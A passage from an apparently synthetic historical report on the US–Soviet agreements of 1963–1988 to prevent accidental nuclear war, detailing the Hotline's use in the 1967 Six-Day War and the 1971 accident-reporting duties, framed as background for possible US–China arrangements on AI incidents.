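# US–Soviet agreements to reduce the risk of accidental war, and what they suggest for US–China arrangements on AI

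## The danger the agreements addressed and what each one requires

Between 1963 and 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union signed five agreements to lower the chance that an accident, a misreading or a collision would start a war between them. The Hotline (1963) is a direct link for written messages between the two capitals. The Accidents Measures Agreement (1971) requires each side to report certain nuclear accidents and alarms. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, or INCSEA (1972), sets rules for warships and military aircraft that meet on and over the high seas. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, or NRRCs (1987), are permanently staffed message offices, one in each capital. A 1988 agreement requires each side to announce its launches of long-range ballistic missiles.

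None of the five agreements limits weapons, which separates them from arms control treaties, though the same negotiators often worked on both. In this report, a risk-reduction agreement is one that leaves arsenals alone and tries to prevent war caused by accident, misreading or loss of control. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* also lists related agreements, including a 1973 pledge to consult when a nuclear conflict threatens and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities.

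### How a war could start that neither government wanted

A nuclear disaster that no leader ordered could start with a technical malfunction, a human failure, an incident that one side misinterprets, or an unauthorized action, according to a short official history in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. Long-range missiles made all of these dangers worse because, as *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) points out, they gave governments less time to judge a warning. A land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes roughly half an hour to reach its target, and a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) may take much less.

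A government that sees something alarming may have to decide what to do before it can find out what it saw. Waiting could let a real attack destroy the missiles it would have answered with, while firing in response to a false alarm would start a war. The government can put its forces on alert instead, but the other side can see the alert and may take it for preparation to strike. Even a small mistake can therefore lead to war if nobody corrects it in time.

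A nuclear weapon could detonate by accident, through a fault or because someone released it without authority. The government of the country it hit could not tell whether this was one accident or the first of many warheads. The government that owned the weapon would at least know that it had given no order, which is what the other side would most need to know. A prompt message saying so would not settle the matter, because an adversary would say the same thing if the attack were deliberate, but sending no message would be worse.

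A false alarm can happen even when no weapon has exploded or been launched. Each side uses warning systems to detect missiles, and the operators sometimes see objects they cannot identify. A failure in the equipment or its communications can also look like interference, which an attacker would have good reason to attempt just before striking.

Test launches are harder to avoid because both countries need them. Each side launched long-range missiles from time to time for testing, for training and to maintain their reliability, according to a White House statement of 31 May 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988). A test missile and an armed one can look the same on radar in the first minutes. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an attack with American submarine-launched missiles, which Alberque and colleagues link to the decay of the Russian military after the Soviet collapse.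 All five agreements were then in force, but none covered the launch because Norway was not a party and a research rocket is neither an ICBM nor an SLBM.

The remaining danger came from ships and aircraft operating close together. In the late 1960s, according to the Federation of American Scientists, American and Soviet ships bumped one another, aircraft passed close to one another, and both ships and aircraft made threatening movements at the other side's forces. A captain who sees guns swing towards his ship has seconds to decide whether he is watching a drill. In May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed after flying dangerously low over the aircraft carrier USS *Essex* off Norway. Alberque and colleagues judge that this came perilously close to setting off a conflict, but they describe no orders or alerts that would show how close. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, cites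 later events involving destroyers, in April 1970 and October 1971, as the point at which something plainly had to be done. Conference remarks published years later by the Naval History and Heritage Command describe both navies as aware that one unplanned incident between such heavily armed ships could have led to a global war.

The remedy for the explosion, the alarm and the test launch is information that reaches the other side before it acts. A message helps less when two ships are already on course to collide. Their crews need rules that both know beforehand, which is why INCSEA is so different from the other agreements.

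### From an understanding to a duty

The history of the NRRCs illustrates most of the terms a reader needs. At their Geneva summit in November 1985, President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to have experts explore the idea of such centres. This was a *political understanding*, a shared position that leaders or officials have stated or reached informally, without a signed text that binds their states. If the experts' work had produced nothing, neither country would have broken an obligation to build the centres.

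That changed on 15 September 1987, when the two states signed an agreement in which each promises that it "shall establish, in its capital," a national centre. The U.S. Department of State publishes the text with a short history of the talks. This promise is a *signed obligation*, a duty in a text that both states signed and treat as binding. The Hotline agreement is a signed obligation like the other four. Its title, "memorandum of understanding", sounds informal, but the 1963 text, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, repeatedly uses the same "shall".

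A *notification* is a message in an agreed form that one state must send the other before or after an event. For instance, when the United States plans to test an ICBM, it must tell Moscow the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The message travels through a *channel*, meaning the equipment, staff and procedure together. The channel between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs) began as a pair of satellite circuits with matching fax machines, operators at both ends, and a rule that Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English.

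An *event-triggered duty* applies only when a described event occurs. For example, the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement requires each side to tell the other immediately about an unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation. The *trigger* is the event that creates the duty, such as a warning system detecting an unidentified object. The *threshold* is how serious the event must be before the duty applies. Under the agreement, a side must report an unidentified object only if the detection "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war between the two countries". Because of this threshold, operators don't have to report every detection, but someone must judge quickly, and on poor information, whether a detection is serious enough to report.

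### Standing, scheduled and event-triggered duties

The five agreements differ in when their duties apply, which affects how hard those duties are to keep and how easily the other side can tell whether they are being kept.

Each government has standing duties to keep its end of the Hotline working continuously, deliver any message promptly to its head of government, and keep its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC) staffed. These duties take money and attention but require no awkward admissions, and the other side will notice a dead line fairly soon.

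A scheduled duty applies to an action that a government has planned. The clearest case is the 1988 agreement, which requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before it launches an ICBM or an SLBM. The launching side picks the date, so it has time to prepare the notice. The other side can compare the notice with what its own warning systems detect. Launching without notice would breach the agreement and alarm the other side, so the launching side has a selfish reason to comply.

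A duty to report triggered by an event is harder for a state to meet. The event is unplanned, the facts are probably still unclear, and the report may reveal a weakness or a blunder to an adversary. The other government might never learn of the event on its own, and then it cannot know that a report was due. A long period without reports could therefore mean that nothing serious happened or that a state withheld a report.

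INCSEA falls under several of these headings. Its rules of conduct are closest to standing duties, because they apply whenever forces meet. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, quotes the core rule as "remaining well clear to avoid risk of collision". The agreement's scheduled parts are advance warning of hazardous activities and a yearly review meeting. The exchange of information after an incident is event-triggered. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) directs commanders to report possible violations promptly, so that the Chief of Naval Operations can take the matter up with the Russian naval attaché, and adds that such exchanges are not diplomatic protests.

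### The five agreements side by side

| Agreement | Signed | Signers (US; Soviet) | Main duty | What sets the duty off | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 20 June 1963, Geneva | Charles Stelle; Semyon Tsarapkin | Keep the link working and deliver messages promptly to the head of government | Nothing for upkeep, which is constant; an incoming message for delivery | The link itself: a telegraph cable circuit with a radio circuit as backup, later satellites |
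| Accidents Measures Agreement | 30 September 1971, Washington | William Rogers; Andrei Gromyko | Report certain nuclear incidents and warning-system alarms at once; announce some missile launches | An unexplained incident with a possible detonation; an unidentified object or signs of interference; a planned launch beyond national territory towards the other side | Hotline for urgent messages, any suitable means for others; NRRCs for launch notices since 1988 |
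| INCSEA | 25 May 1972, Moscow | John Warner; Sergei Gorshkov | Keep clear, simulate no attacks, warn of hazards, share information on incidents | An encounter between forces; a planned hazardous activity; an incident | Signals and radio between crews; public notices to airmen and mariners; naval attachés |
| NRRCs | 15 September 1987, Washington | George Shultz; Eduard Shevardnadze | Run a national centre and send agreed notifications through it | Nothing for upkeep; a notice that falls due under another agreement | Dedicated satellite link between the centres, at first by fax |
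| Launch notification agreement | 31 May 1988, Moscow | George Shultz; Eduard Shevardnadze | Give at least 24 hours' notice of date, launch area and impact area | Any planned ICBM or SLBM launch | NRRCs |

Missile launches appear in several rows because the earlier agreements left gaps, which the U.S. Department of State describes in its short history of the 1988 agreement. The 1971 agreement requires notice only of launches that leave national territory in the direction of the other side. INCSEA requires a public notice when a missile will endanger ships or aircraft at sea, but that notice can close an area without revealing that the hazard is a missile. Pilots can then avoid the area, but an officer at a warning station needs to know that the missile on the screen is a test. The 1988 agreement required each government to give the other that information for every ICBM and SLBM launch.

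The table also shows that later agreements relied on earlier ones. The Accidents Measures Agreement required new messages, with urgent ones to be sent over the existing Hotline. The 1988 agreement needed only six short articles, partly because the NRRCs had opened two months earlier. The NRRCs did not replace the Hotline, which remained the line for heads of government. At first, the only messages the NRRCs were required to carry were launch notices, not reports of accidents.

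All five agreements entered into force on the day they were signed, without a Senate treaty vote. The State Department's *Direct communications link, memorandum of understanding, with annex* records entry into force on signature for the Hotline, and the 1971, 1987 and 1988 agreements each provide for it in a closing article. For INCSEA, the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* and the U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* give 25 May 1972 as the date of both signature and entry into force.

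Unlike the five agreements, the SALT II arms treaty of 1979 went to the Senate for approval. It would have required both countries to announce certain ICBM launches, but President Jimmy Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the requirement never took effect. Because the five agreements did not go through the Senate, their modest promises about messages could survive when a larger arms treaty failed. They were still just as binding between the two states.

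### The question

*White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (Kennedy, 1963) called the Hotline agreement "a limited but practical step forward" when it was signed and expressed hope for further steps. More agreements followed over the next 25 years, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 supplied much of the early urgency. In each case, a position that leaders or officials had held informally eventually became a duty that bound both states. The historical half of this report's question is how that happened and whether the informal stage contributed to it.

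In September 2026, Washington announced a channel with Beijing for AI incidents, which raises the question of whether the two countries could reach similar agreements on AI. Here, an AI incident means a serious malfunction, unauthorized action or misuse of an AI system. Unlike missile tests, these incidents can't be scheduled, so a duty to report them would have to apply when one occurs. Both governments would have to agree on what kinds of events to report and how serious they must be. They have so far published no agreed definition of an AI incident.

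## The direct line between the two leaders, 1963

The Hotline was the least demanding of the five agreements. It gave the two leaders a quick way to write to each other but did not require them to use it.

### The idea before the Cuban crisis

In 1958 Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine *Parade*, began pressing officials in Washington for a direct link between the two leaders (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*). In 1960 Gorkin put the idea to the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, and to John F. Kennedy, who was then running for president. Both expressed interest. In 1961 Kennedy's Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, advised him to propose a direct telephone line at the Vienna summit in June, but nobody raised it there.

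Schelling wanted a link between the leaders to help limit and end a war, as well as prevent a mistaken one. He thought the two sides might keep a war limited through tacit signals, but that it was unwise to count on this. To stop a war that neither side had intended, the leaders would also need to communicate while it was going on. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, quotes Schelling's warning that the means of doing so "may not exist unless somebody has thought to provide them".

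The Soviet Union had proposed safeguards against surprise attack as early as 1954, and a conference of experts met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss the subject but achieved little. In September 1961 Kennedy presented a disarmament programme to the United Nations that listed "failure of communication" among the risks to study. In April 1962 the United States gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the main negotiating forum in Geneva, a draft treaty outline that called for "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government. In July the Soviet Union added better communications between heads of government to its own draft.

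By the summer of 1962, both governments had asked in writing for a link, but they still didn't have one. The Soviet proposal was part of a plan for general and complete disarmament, and Moscow would not separate it from the rest. In Washington, according to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*, a presidential task force recommended a link, but neither the military nor the State Department approved. That account is hard to reconcile with Rusk's own advice to Kennedy.

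### October 1962

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to negotiate through their embassies. According to a 1963 *New York Times* report quoted by the history blog Dead Presidents Daily (2007), governments sent diplomatic messages to their embassies over ordinary commercial circuits, and someone had to encode, transmit, decode, translate and deliver each one, which often took hours.

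One message from Khrushchev took more than 12 hours to process, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013). That figure comes from a popular history article and may not be typical, though Miller also cites an account of messages delayed by many hours. By comparison, an ICBM needs about 30 minutes to reach its target. At one point Kennedy and his advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow intended, because they had no quick way to ask.

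On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted to the Geneva committee a working paper on reducing the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The paper again proposed a link between capitals, but this time Washington said the two sides could adopt the paper's measures one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963. Four days later the two delegates, Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, opened direct talks at the American delegation's headquarters, according to an Associated Press report in Papers Past's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest*. They signed the agreement on 20 June, a little over ten weeks later.

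The idea of a direct line was at least four years old by the time of the Cuban missile crisis, which seems to have removed the obstacles to it. Gale credits the crisis with overcoming the objections in Washington, and within six months Moscow had agreed to accept the link without the rest of its disarmament plan. Moscow's reasons for changing its mind are harder to establish, but the timing suggests the crisis was the cause.

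### What the memorandum and annex require

The memorandum has three short paragraphs. It makes each government responsible for the arrangements on its own territory, for keeping the line working, and for delivering messages promptly. The practical details are in the annex, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces.

Messages were to travel over a telegraph cable circuit from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) puts the cable circuit's length at 10,000 miles. Operators at the two ends coordinated their work over a radio circuit through Tangier, which would also carry the messages if the cable failed. Each terminal therefore needed equipment that could switch quickly between the two circuits.

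Each leader would write in his own language, so the two governments exchanged teleprinters, machines that print text sent over a telegraph line. The Soviet Union gave the United States four sets that printed Russian, and the United States gave the Soviet Union four that printed English. Each set came with a year's supply of spare parts, and neither government paid the other. The receiving side did the translating, so it had the sender's exact words and could reread them when a phrase mattered.

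Encryption was more delicate because two adversaries had to share a cipher. The United States sold the Soviet Union four sets of encoding equipment. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* identifies the original cipher machine as the ETCRRM. It combined each message with random characters from a punched tape, so only someone with a matching tape could recover the text. Each government prepared the tapes for the messages it would send and gave matching copies to the other side's embassy in its own capital. Presumably this also let both governments avoid revealing the ciphers they used for other purposes.

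The Soviet Union paid to lease the cable from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for the section from Washington to London, and the two countries split the cost of the section from London to Helsinki. For the radio circuit, each side paid to transmit its own messages.

The annex tells each government to name an agency responsible for the link and lets the two agencies agree on operating instructions and improvements. It sets no testing schedule, but the operators could work out routine matters like this without sending diplomats back to Geneva. After the line opened on 30 August 1963, Washington tested it with the typist's sentence about the quick brown fox, followed by the ten digits, and Moscow sent a poetic description of a Moscow sunset.

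### Written messages, and no duty to send them

The direct line was a teleprinter link, and there was never a red telephone. Rusk originally suggested a voice line, but officials chose text because they feared that a conversation could make a crisis worse. A leader on the telephone might lose his temper, phrase something badly or commit himself too soon, and an interpreter working at speed might mistranslate a crucial word. Simon and Simon describe the teleprinter as a "cooler medium" that would give leaders time to think about their replies.

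The memorandum's only guidance on when to use the link is its opening phrase, "for use in time of emergency". It doesn't define an emergency or require either government to send a message, answer one or tell the truth in it. A government that accidentally launched a missile and kept silent would not have broken the agreement, as long as its equipment was working.

The United States deliberately avoided listing in advance the situations in which the leaders might use the link, arguing in its December 1962 paper that a list was neither necessary nor desirable. It thought they should generally keep the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation, so that use for other matters would not make it less effective. An agreement on those terms is easy to sign because neither side has to admit anything or argue over definitions. The link's value then depends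 entirely on what the leaders choose to do with it.

### June 1967

For almost four years, until June 1967, the only messages on the line were annual New Year's greetings, according to *Hot Line*, a page on The Liberty Incident, a website about the attack on the USS *Liberty*. When the first real message arrived, Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, discovered that the American terminal was in the Pentagon and had the line extended to the White House.

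The occasion was the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, the United States favoured Israel, and each superpower worried that the other might intervene. Kosygin and Johnson, who had by then succeeded Khrushchev and Kennedy, exchanged 20 messages between 5 and 10 June, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records. Simon and Simon count 19 and identify the twentieth as a telegram from Rusk to the Soviet foreign minister, retransmitted over the link. The Soviet messages averaged 99 words in Russian and the American ones 167 in English. All times below are Washington time.

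Kosygin's first message reached Washington at 7:59 on the morning of 5 June, a few hours after the fighting began. He called for an end to the fighting and asked the United States to use its influence on Israel. Johnson replied that he had already appealed to the governments in the region and would support action in the United Nations Security Council (Johnson, 1967, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*). The reply reached the Moscow terminal at 8:59, twelve minutes after Johnson approved it.

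Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in Washington during the war, and the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records his later recollection of one slip. The American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Kosygin, so Johnson's reply was addressed to "Comrade Kosygin". The Russians wondered whether the president was making fun of them.

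On 6 June the link worked faster than the diplomats it was supposed to help. Kosygin demanded a cease-fire and a withdrawal of forces. Johnson answered that morning by proposing a resolution that called for both, and his message reached Moscow at 10:43. Kosygin then sent nothing for more than eight hours. Meanwhile the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, Nikolai Fedorenko, was waiting for instructions from the foreign ministry, which could not reach New York as quickly as Kosygin could reach Johnson. A deputy foreign minister eventually telephoned him on an open line. Fedorenko agreed to a cease-fire with no withdrawal, although Thompson thought Washington would probably have accepted a withdrawal clause too.

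Accounts differ on what Kosygin wanted by then. Simon and Simon say his evening message accepted the simple cease-fire, but Thompson remembered him wanting to get away from it. Johnson replied that the Security Council had just adopted the resolution unanimously, which made it hard for Moscow to reopen the matter.

Two days later, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship in the Mediterranean, and the United States sent aircraft to the scene. Egypt had been accusing the Americans of fighting on Israel's side, so Soviet officers might easily have misread the American flights. Johnson used the line to tell Kosygin what had happened and where the aircraft were going. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Thompson said the message made a big impression on the Russians. Rusk told senators the next day that the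 line was invented for this purpose, according to the transcript in Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*.

The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June. Israel was advancing into Syria despite having accepted a cease-fire, and Kosygin warned that if the advance did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union would act on its own, including by military means. He wrote that such action "may bring us into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". The two men exchanged six messages in just over three hours. The Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* lists the notations on these messages, which make it possible to follow each one almost minute by minute.

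| From | Approved by Johnson | Sent | Reached the other terminal | Reached Johnson in English | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosygin | – | 8:48 | 8:52 | 9:05 | Threat to act, including by military means |
| Johnson | 9:30 | 9:39 | No time listed | – | Calm reply with no counter-threat |
| Kosygin | – | 9:44 | 9:52 | 10:05 | Israel is still advancing towards Damascus |
| Johnson | 10:50 | 10:58 | No time listed | – | Israel regards the cease-fire as in effect; has Moscow pressed Syria? |
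| Kosygin | – | 11:31 | 11:34 | 11:43 | Moscow has been in touch with Damascus |
| Johnson | 11:54 | 11:58 | 11:59 | – | Friendlier close, with hopes for cooperation |

Having the message in writing helped in the first few minutes. Thompson checked the Russian original to make sure it contained the words "including military", which he could not have done with a telephone call. Johnson's advisers then debated whether a polite answer would look like backing down, and Johnson decided to send one anyway. Nicholas Katzenbach, the Under Secretary of State, left the room early to press the Israeli ambassador for a cease-fire, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*.

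The timing of the messages also suggests that writing slows leaders down only if they want to slow down. Johnson spent 11 to 45 minutes on each reply after reading Kosygin's message. Kosygin's second message left Moscow five minutes after Washington sent Johnson's first. It directly rebutted Johnson, telling him that his information about an end to Israeli operations in Syria was "not borne out", so Kosygin cannot have spent long considering it.

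It is unclear how much the Hotline did to end the crisis. Israel had captured the Golan Heights by then and was ready to stop. Officials in the Situation Room learned from the televised Security Council proceedings that Israel considered the cease-fire to be in effect. Johnson also backed up his calm words with force, ordering the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast, according to McNamara. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to the level-headed American reaction. The Hotline at least allowed Kosygin to learn of that reaction before his own deadline ran out, whereas embassy telegrams would have been too slow at the speed they traveled in October 1962.

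### How well the equipment worked

The Department of Defense evaluated the link in 1977 for the president's national security adviser. Its *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* describes three American terminals. The main one was in the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, with an alternate near Fort Ritchie in Maryland and a third in the White House. Staff from the Pentagon terminal tested the Maryland one every month, and the operators in Washington and Moscow were in contact every hour.

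Before sending a president's message, the duty officer in the Pentagon had to confirm with the White House Situation Room that the text was authentic and that the president had approved it. Even so, the Department of Defense estimated that a two- or three-sentence message in a nuclear emergency could reach Moscow within five minutes. Translating an incoming message had usually taken about ten minutes.

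Those estimates fit the times from 1967 fairly well. On 10 June, Johnson had Moscow's messages in English 12 to 21 minutes after Moscow sent them. The longer delays came before transmission. On the evening of 6 June, 38 minutes passed between Johnson's approval of a message and its dispatch, and the message then took five minutes to reach the Moscow terminal.

The Pentagon knew much less about the Soviet end. It said Soviet leaders gave messages their immediate attention and delivery in Moscow seemed extremely rapid, but it didn't know the delivery procedure. It was also judging from few cases and evaluating a system it ran.

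In September 1971, the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, one through the American-led Intelsat system and one through the Soviet Molniya satellites, with several terminals in each country. The SALT delegations had set up a working group on the direct line because they feared it might fail or not survive an attack, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*. The satellite circuits did not enter official service until January 1978. The two sides then closed the radio circuit and kept the cable as a backup.

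President Reagan proposed adding fax machines to the line in May 1983, and on 17 July 1984 the two governments agreed to add them. Fax was faster than teletype and could carry maps and charts, which might help show where a ship or a missile is. Under the agreement text published by the U.S. Department of State, fax messages would be encrypted with random data on floppy disks instead of the old cipher tapes. The fax service began in 1986.

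Neither upgrade was likely to let leaders use the link to stop a nuclear war once it had started, as Schelling had hoped they could. Miller cites a Harvard group's 1983 warning that the Hotline might not survive more than a very limited nuclear exchange. The analyst Desmond Ball reached much the same conclusion in 1991.

### Threats, deception and silence

Critics of hotlines point out that a leader can use one to threaten as easily as to reassure. Kosygin used the link to make a threat on 10 June 1967. During the war between India and Pakistan in 1971, Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, used it "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow, as he put it in his memoirs. President Carter said he used it to send the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The official history in *Hot Line Agreements* omits these uses. Its account of 1967 mentions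 only the reassurance about American fleet movements.

The objection is fair, but it probably overstates the link's role. Moscow had already threatened Washington without the link in May 1967, through a KGB officer and then in a letter from Kosygin, and it issued a veiled public threat on 9 June. The link added speed, which can make a crisis more or less dangerous. A leader can't sensibly set a deadline of a few hours if his message takes twelve hours to arrive, so a fast line makes such ultimatums possible, but it is also the only way to answer them in time.

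Whether Moscow used the line to deceive Washington is harder to assess. Simon and Simon suspect that Moscow drafted Kosygin's first message before the war began and sent it to buy time for the Arab armies. Kosygin had inspected the hotline equipment beforehand and remarked that he might need it soon. His message was oddly vague, and it mentioned fighting only between Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been involved for hours. This evidence is circumstantial, and Simon and Simon concede that Moscow may not have known about the other fronts. Even if they are right, the deception achieved little, because Johnson's reply committed him to nothing he had not already decided to do.

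Speed can also be a disadvantage. On 10 June a KGB officer, Boris Sedov, had orders to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened. The leaders had already finished their argument by the time the two men ate. A slower exchange would have let Kosygin hear the official's answer before the argument ended.

Silence may be the most serious problem, and the memorandum does the least about it. From 12 May to 4 June 1967, as Egypt expelled United Nations troops and closed a strait that Israel regarded as vital, the two leaders exchanged letters through their embassies and did not use the Hotline. Simon and Simon know of 11 episodes in which one side or the other used the link during the Cold War, but scholars have ready access only to the messages from 1967, so nobody can say how often a message came late or went unanswered. Neither government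 could have complained of a breach, because the duty to notify the other in certain emergencies came only with the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents.

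## The duty to report nuclear accidents and unexplained events, 1971

The Accidents Measures Agreement required each government, at least in some cases, to tell the other if it lost control of a nuclear weapon. It also covered alarms in missile warning systems, though it is much harder to judge when the other side needs to know about those.

### What each side wanted

The agreement came out of SALT, the arms talks that began in 1969. According to the official history that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the two delegations also discussed accidental war in the early sessions and found that both governments were worried about it. They set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on the Hotline.

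The Soviet delegation at first wanted much more than an exchange of information. In April 1970 Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, reported to Washington that his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, wanted safeguards against accidental and unauthorized launches, including some that the two countries would take jointly. Semenov also wanted them to agree on what to do after such a launch, and on how to lower the chance that a third party's attack would provoke a war. His only concrete example was a geographical limit on patrols by missile submarines, which would in effect have been arms control. A note to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation* quotes the report.

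Washington did not want joint systems, and in May 1970 it had its delegation redraft a statement to avoid any hint of them, according to *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (Lambert, 1973), a US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency paper. The statement answered Semenov's remark that, thanks to early warning, a country's missiles might already be in flight when the enemy struck their silos. Smith asked whether a government should fire on the "possibly fallible" signals of its warning systems. A Soviet general, Ogarkov, complained privately that the Americans should not have raised the matter, and claimed that Soviet forces had been applying doctrine from American manuals. Smith then quoted Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who had called launching on warning very dangerous, and invited Moscow to make a similar statement. Lambert records no such Soviet statement. Semenov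 thanked Smith for the clarification, and another Soviet delegate later said that Moscow considered the question closed.

The 1971 agreement requires each government to notify the other of certain alarms but leaves both free to fire nuclear weapons in response to one. Whether to allow this was probably the most important question the two sides could have settled, because a false alarm is most dangerous when a government plans to fire on warning.

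The third party Semenov had in mind was probably China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on their shared border in 1969. American officials certainly thought of China in this context. The *Index* to the U.S. Department of State's SALT records lists "provocative attacks" under China. In June 1970 Henry Kissinger sent President Nixon a record of a conversation with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in which Kissinger had remarked that Moscow's idea of a limited agreement was to restrict missile defences to those against attacks by third countries. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside the passage. His note is better evidence of how he read the Soviet position than of what Moscow wanted.

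The signed text contains no patrol limits, no joint systems and no measures against an attack by a third country. Its preamble states that the agreement is not contrary to the interests of any other country, which would be unusual wording for a pact aimed at Beijing. Nixon also had his own reason to avoid such a pact, because he had announced in July 1971 that he would visit China. The Soviet idea may survive in part in the duty to report an unexplained incident, which is not confined to American and Soviet weapons. It would apply if a bomb of unknown origin exploded and either side feared a nuclear war as a result, but it would only require the two governments to send each other a message.

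Dropping these proposals left a text the two sides could sign on its own. On 4 August 1971 Nixon authorized Smith to tell the Soviet delegation that the United States would conclude a separate executive agreement without waiting for the rest of SALT, according to the National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971). Nixon wanted to consult allies and Congress before the signing. The two sides signed eight weeks later, on 30 September. The Hotline had come about similarly, after Moscow agreed to separate it from general disarmament.

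### What the articles require

A duty to report an event has seven parts: the trigger, the threshold, who decides whether the event meets it, the deadline, the content of the report, the channel, and the consequence of failing to report. Four articles of the 1971 agreement deal with notification, but in the text published by the U.S. Department of State, they specify some of these parts much more fully than others.

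| | Article 2: possible detonation | Article 3: warning systems | Article 4: missile launches | Article 5: other unexplained incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident in which a nuclear weapon may detonate | Detection of unidentified objects, or signs of interference with warning systems or their communications | A planned launch that will go beyond national territory towards the other side | Any other situation involving an unexplained nuclear incident |
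| Threshold | The incident "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war" | The same, with "between the two countries" added | None apart from distance and direction | A message is "warranted by the interests of averting the risk" of nuclear war |
| Who judges | Not stated; in practice the reporting state | Not stated; in practice the reporting state | The launching state, from its own flight plan | Each state, "in its view" |
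| Deadline | Immediately | Immediately | In advance, with no minimum | None |
| Content | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Channel | Mainly the Hotline | Mainly the Hotline | Any suitable means, unless urgent | The Hotline if urgent |
| Consequence of silence | A breach if the incident met the threshold; no penalty | A breach if the event met the threshold; no penalty | A breach; no penalty | No breach, because a message is optional |

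Article 1 is missing from the table because it creates a standing duty. Each side must maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons. That phrase lets each side decide what is necessary, and neither gained a right to inspect the other's safeguards. The article is what remained of Semenov's proposal for joint measures.

Article 2 requires each side to notify the other of a possible nuclear explosion. The side whose weapon is involved must also immediately try to disarm or destroy it before it does any damage. Because the duty to notify covers possible explosions, a government can't wait for someone to confirm one before reporting it. But if a crew loses a bomb at sea and everyone is sure that it cannot explode, the loss falls outside Article 2.

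Article 3 requires the side that fears an attack to report the alarm, since only that side knows about it and the other may be able to explain it. But reporting reveals something about what the radars can see, and if the adversary is jamming them, it also confirms that the jamming works. A government has to disclose this when it trusts the other side least.

Article 4 covers planned missile launches, so its notices are the easiest to give. It requires notice "in advance", which could mean a week or five minutes. The 1988 agreement set a minimum notice period but did not replace the earlier duties, which its preamble reaffirms (reproduced in Russian Life, 2009).

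Article 5 covers the widest range of events and demands the least. In any other unexplained nuclear incident, each side must act in a way that makes the other less likely to misread its actions. Each side decides for itself whether to send a message or ask for information.

The agreement sets no penalty for breaking any of these duties and no procedure for settling disputes. Article 7 provides for consultations, but only "as mutually agreed", so a government that suspected a missed report could ask to discuss it, and the other could decline.

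### Six coded messages

The 1971 agreement did not specify what a notification should say, which left an officer who had to notify Moscow immediately to draft the message under pressure. On 30 September 1976, five years to the day after the agreement, the two sides signed a protocol in Geneva that provided wording in advance. They negotiated it in the Standing Consultative Commission, a US–Soviet body that dealt with questions about the SALT agreements, and it took effect in March 1977. The protocol may have remained entirely secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

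The Department of Defense attached the protocol to its 1977 evaluation of the Hotline. An urgent message consists of the code word ATOM and a three-digit number. Each side keeps the full text for each number, so the operators only have to send the code word and the number.

| Code | Situation | What the sender's full text adds | What the receiver must send back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | A possible nuclear detonation | Details will follow | Information, as it thinks necessary |
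| ATOM 222 | Unidentified objects detected by warning systems | A request for urgent clarification and a promise of more information | Appropriate information, urgently |
| ATOM 333 | Interference with warning systems or their communications | The same request and promise | Appropriate information, urgently |
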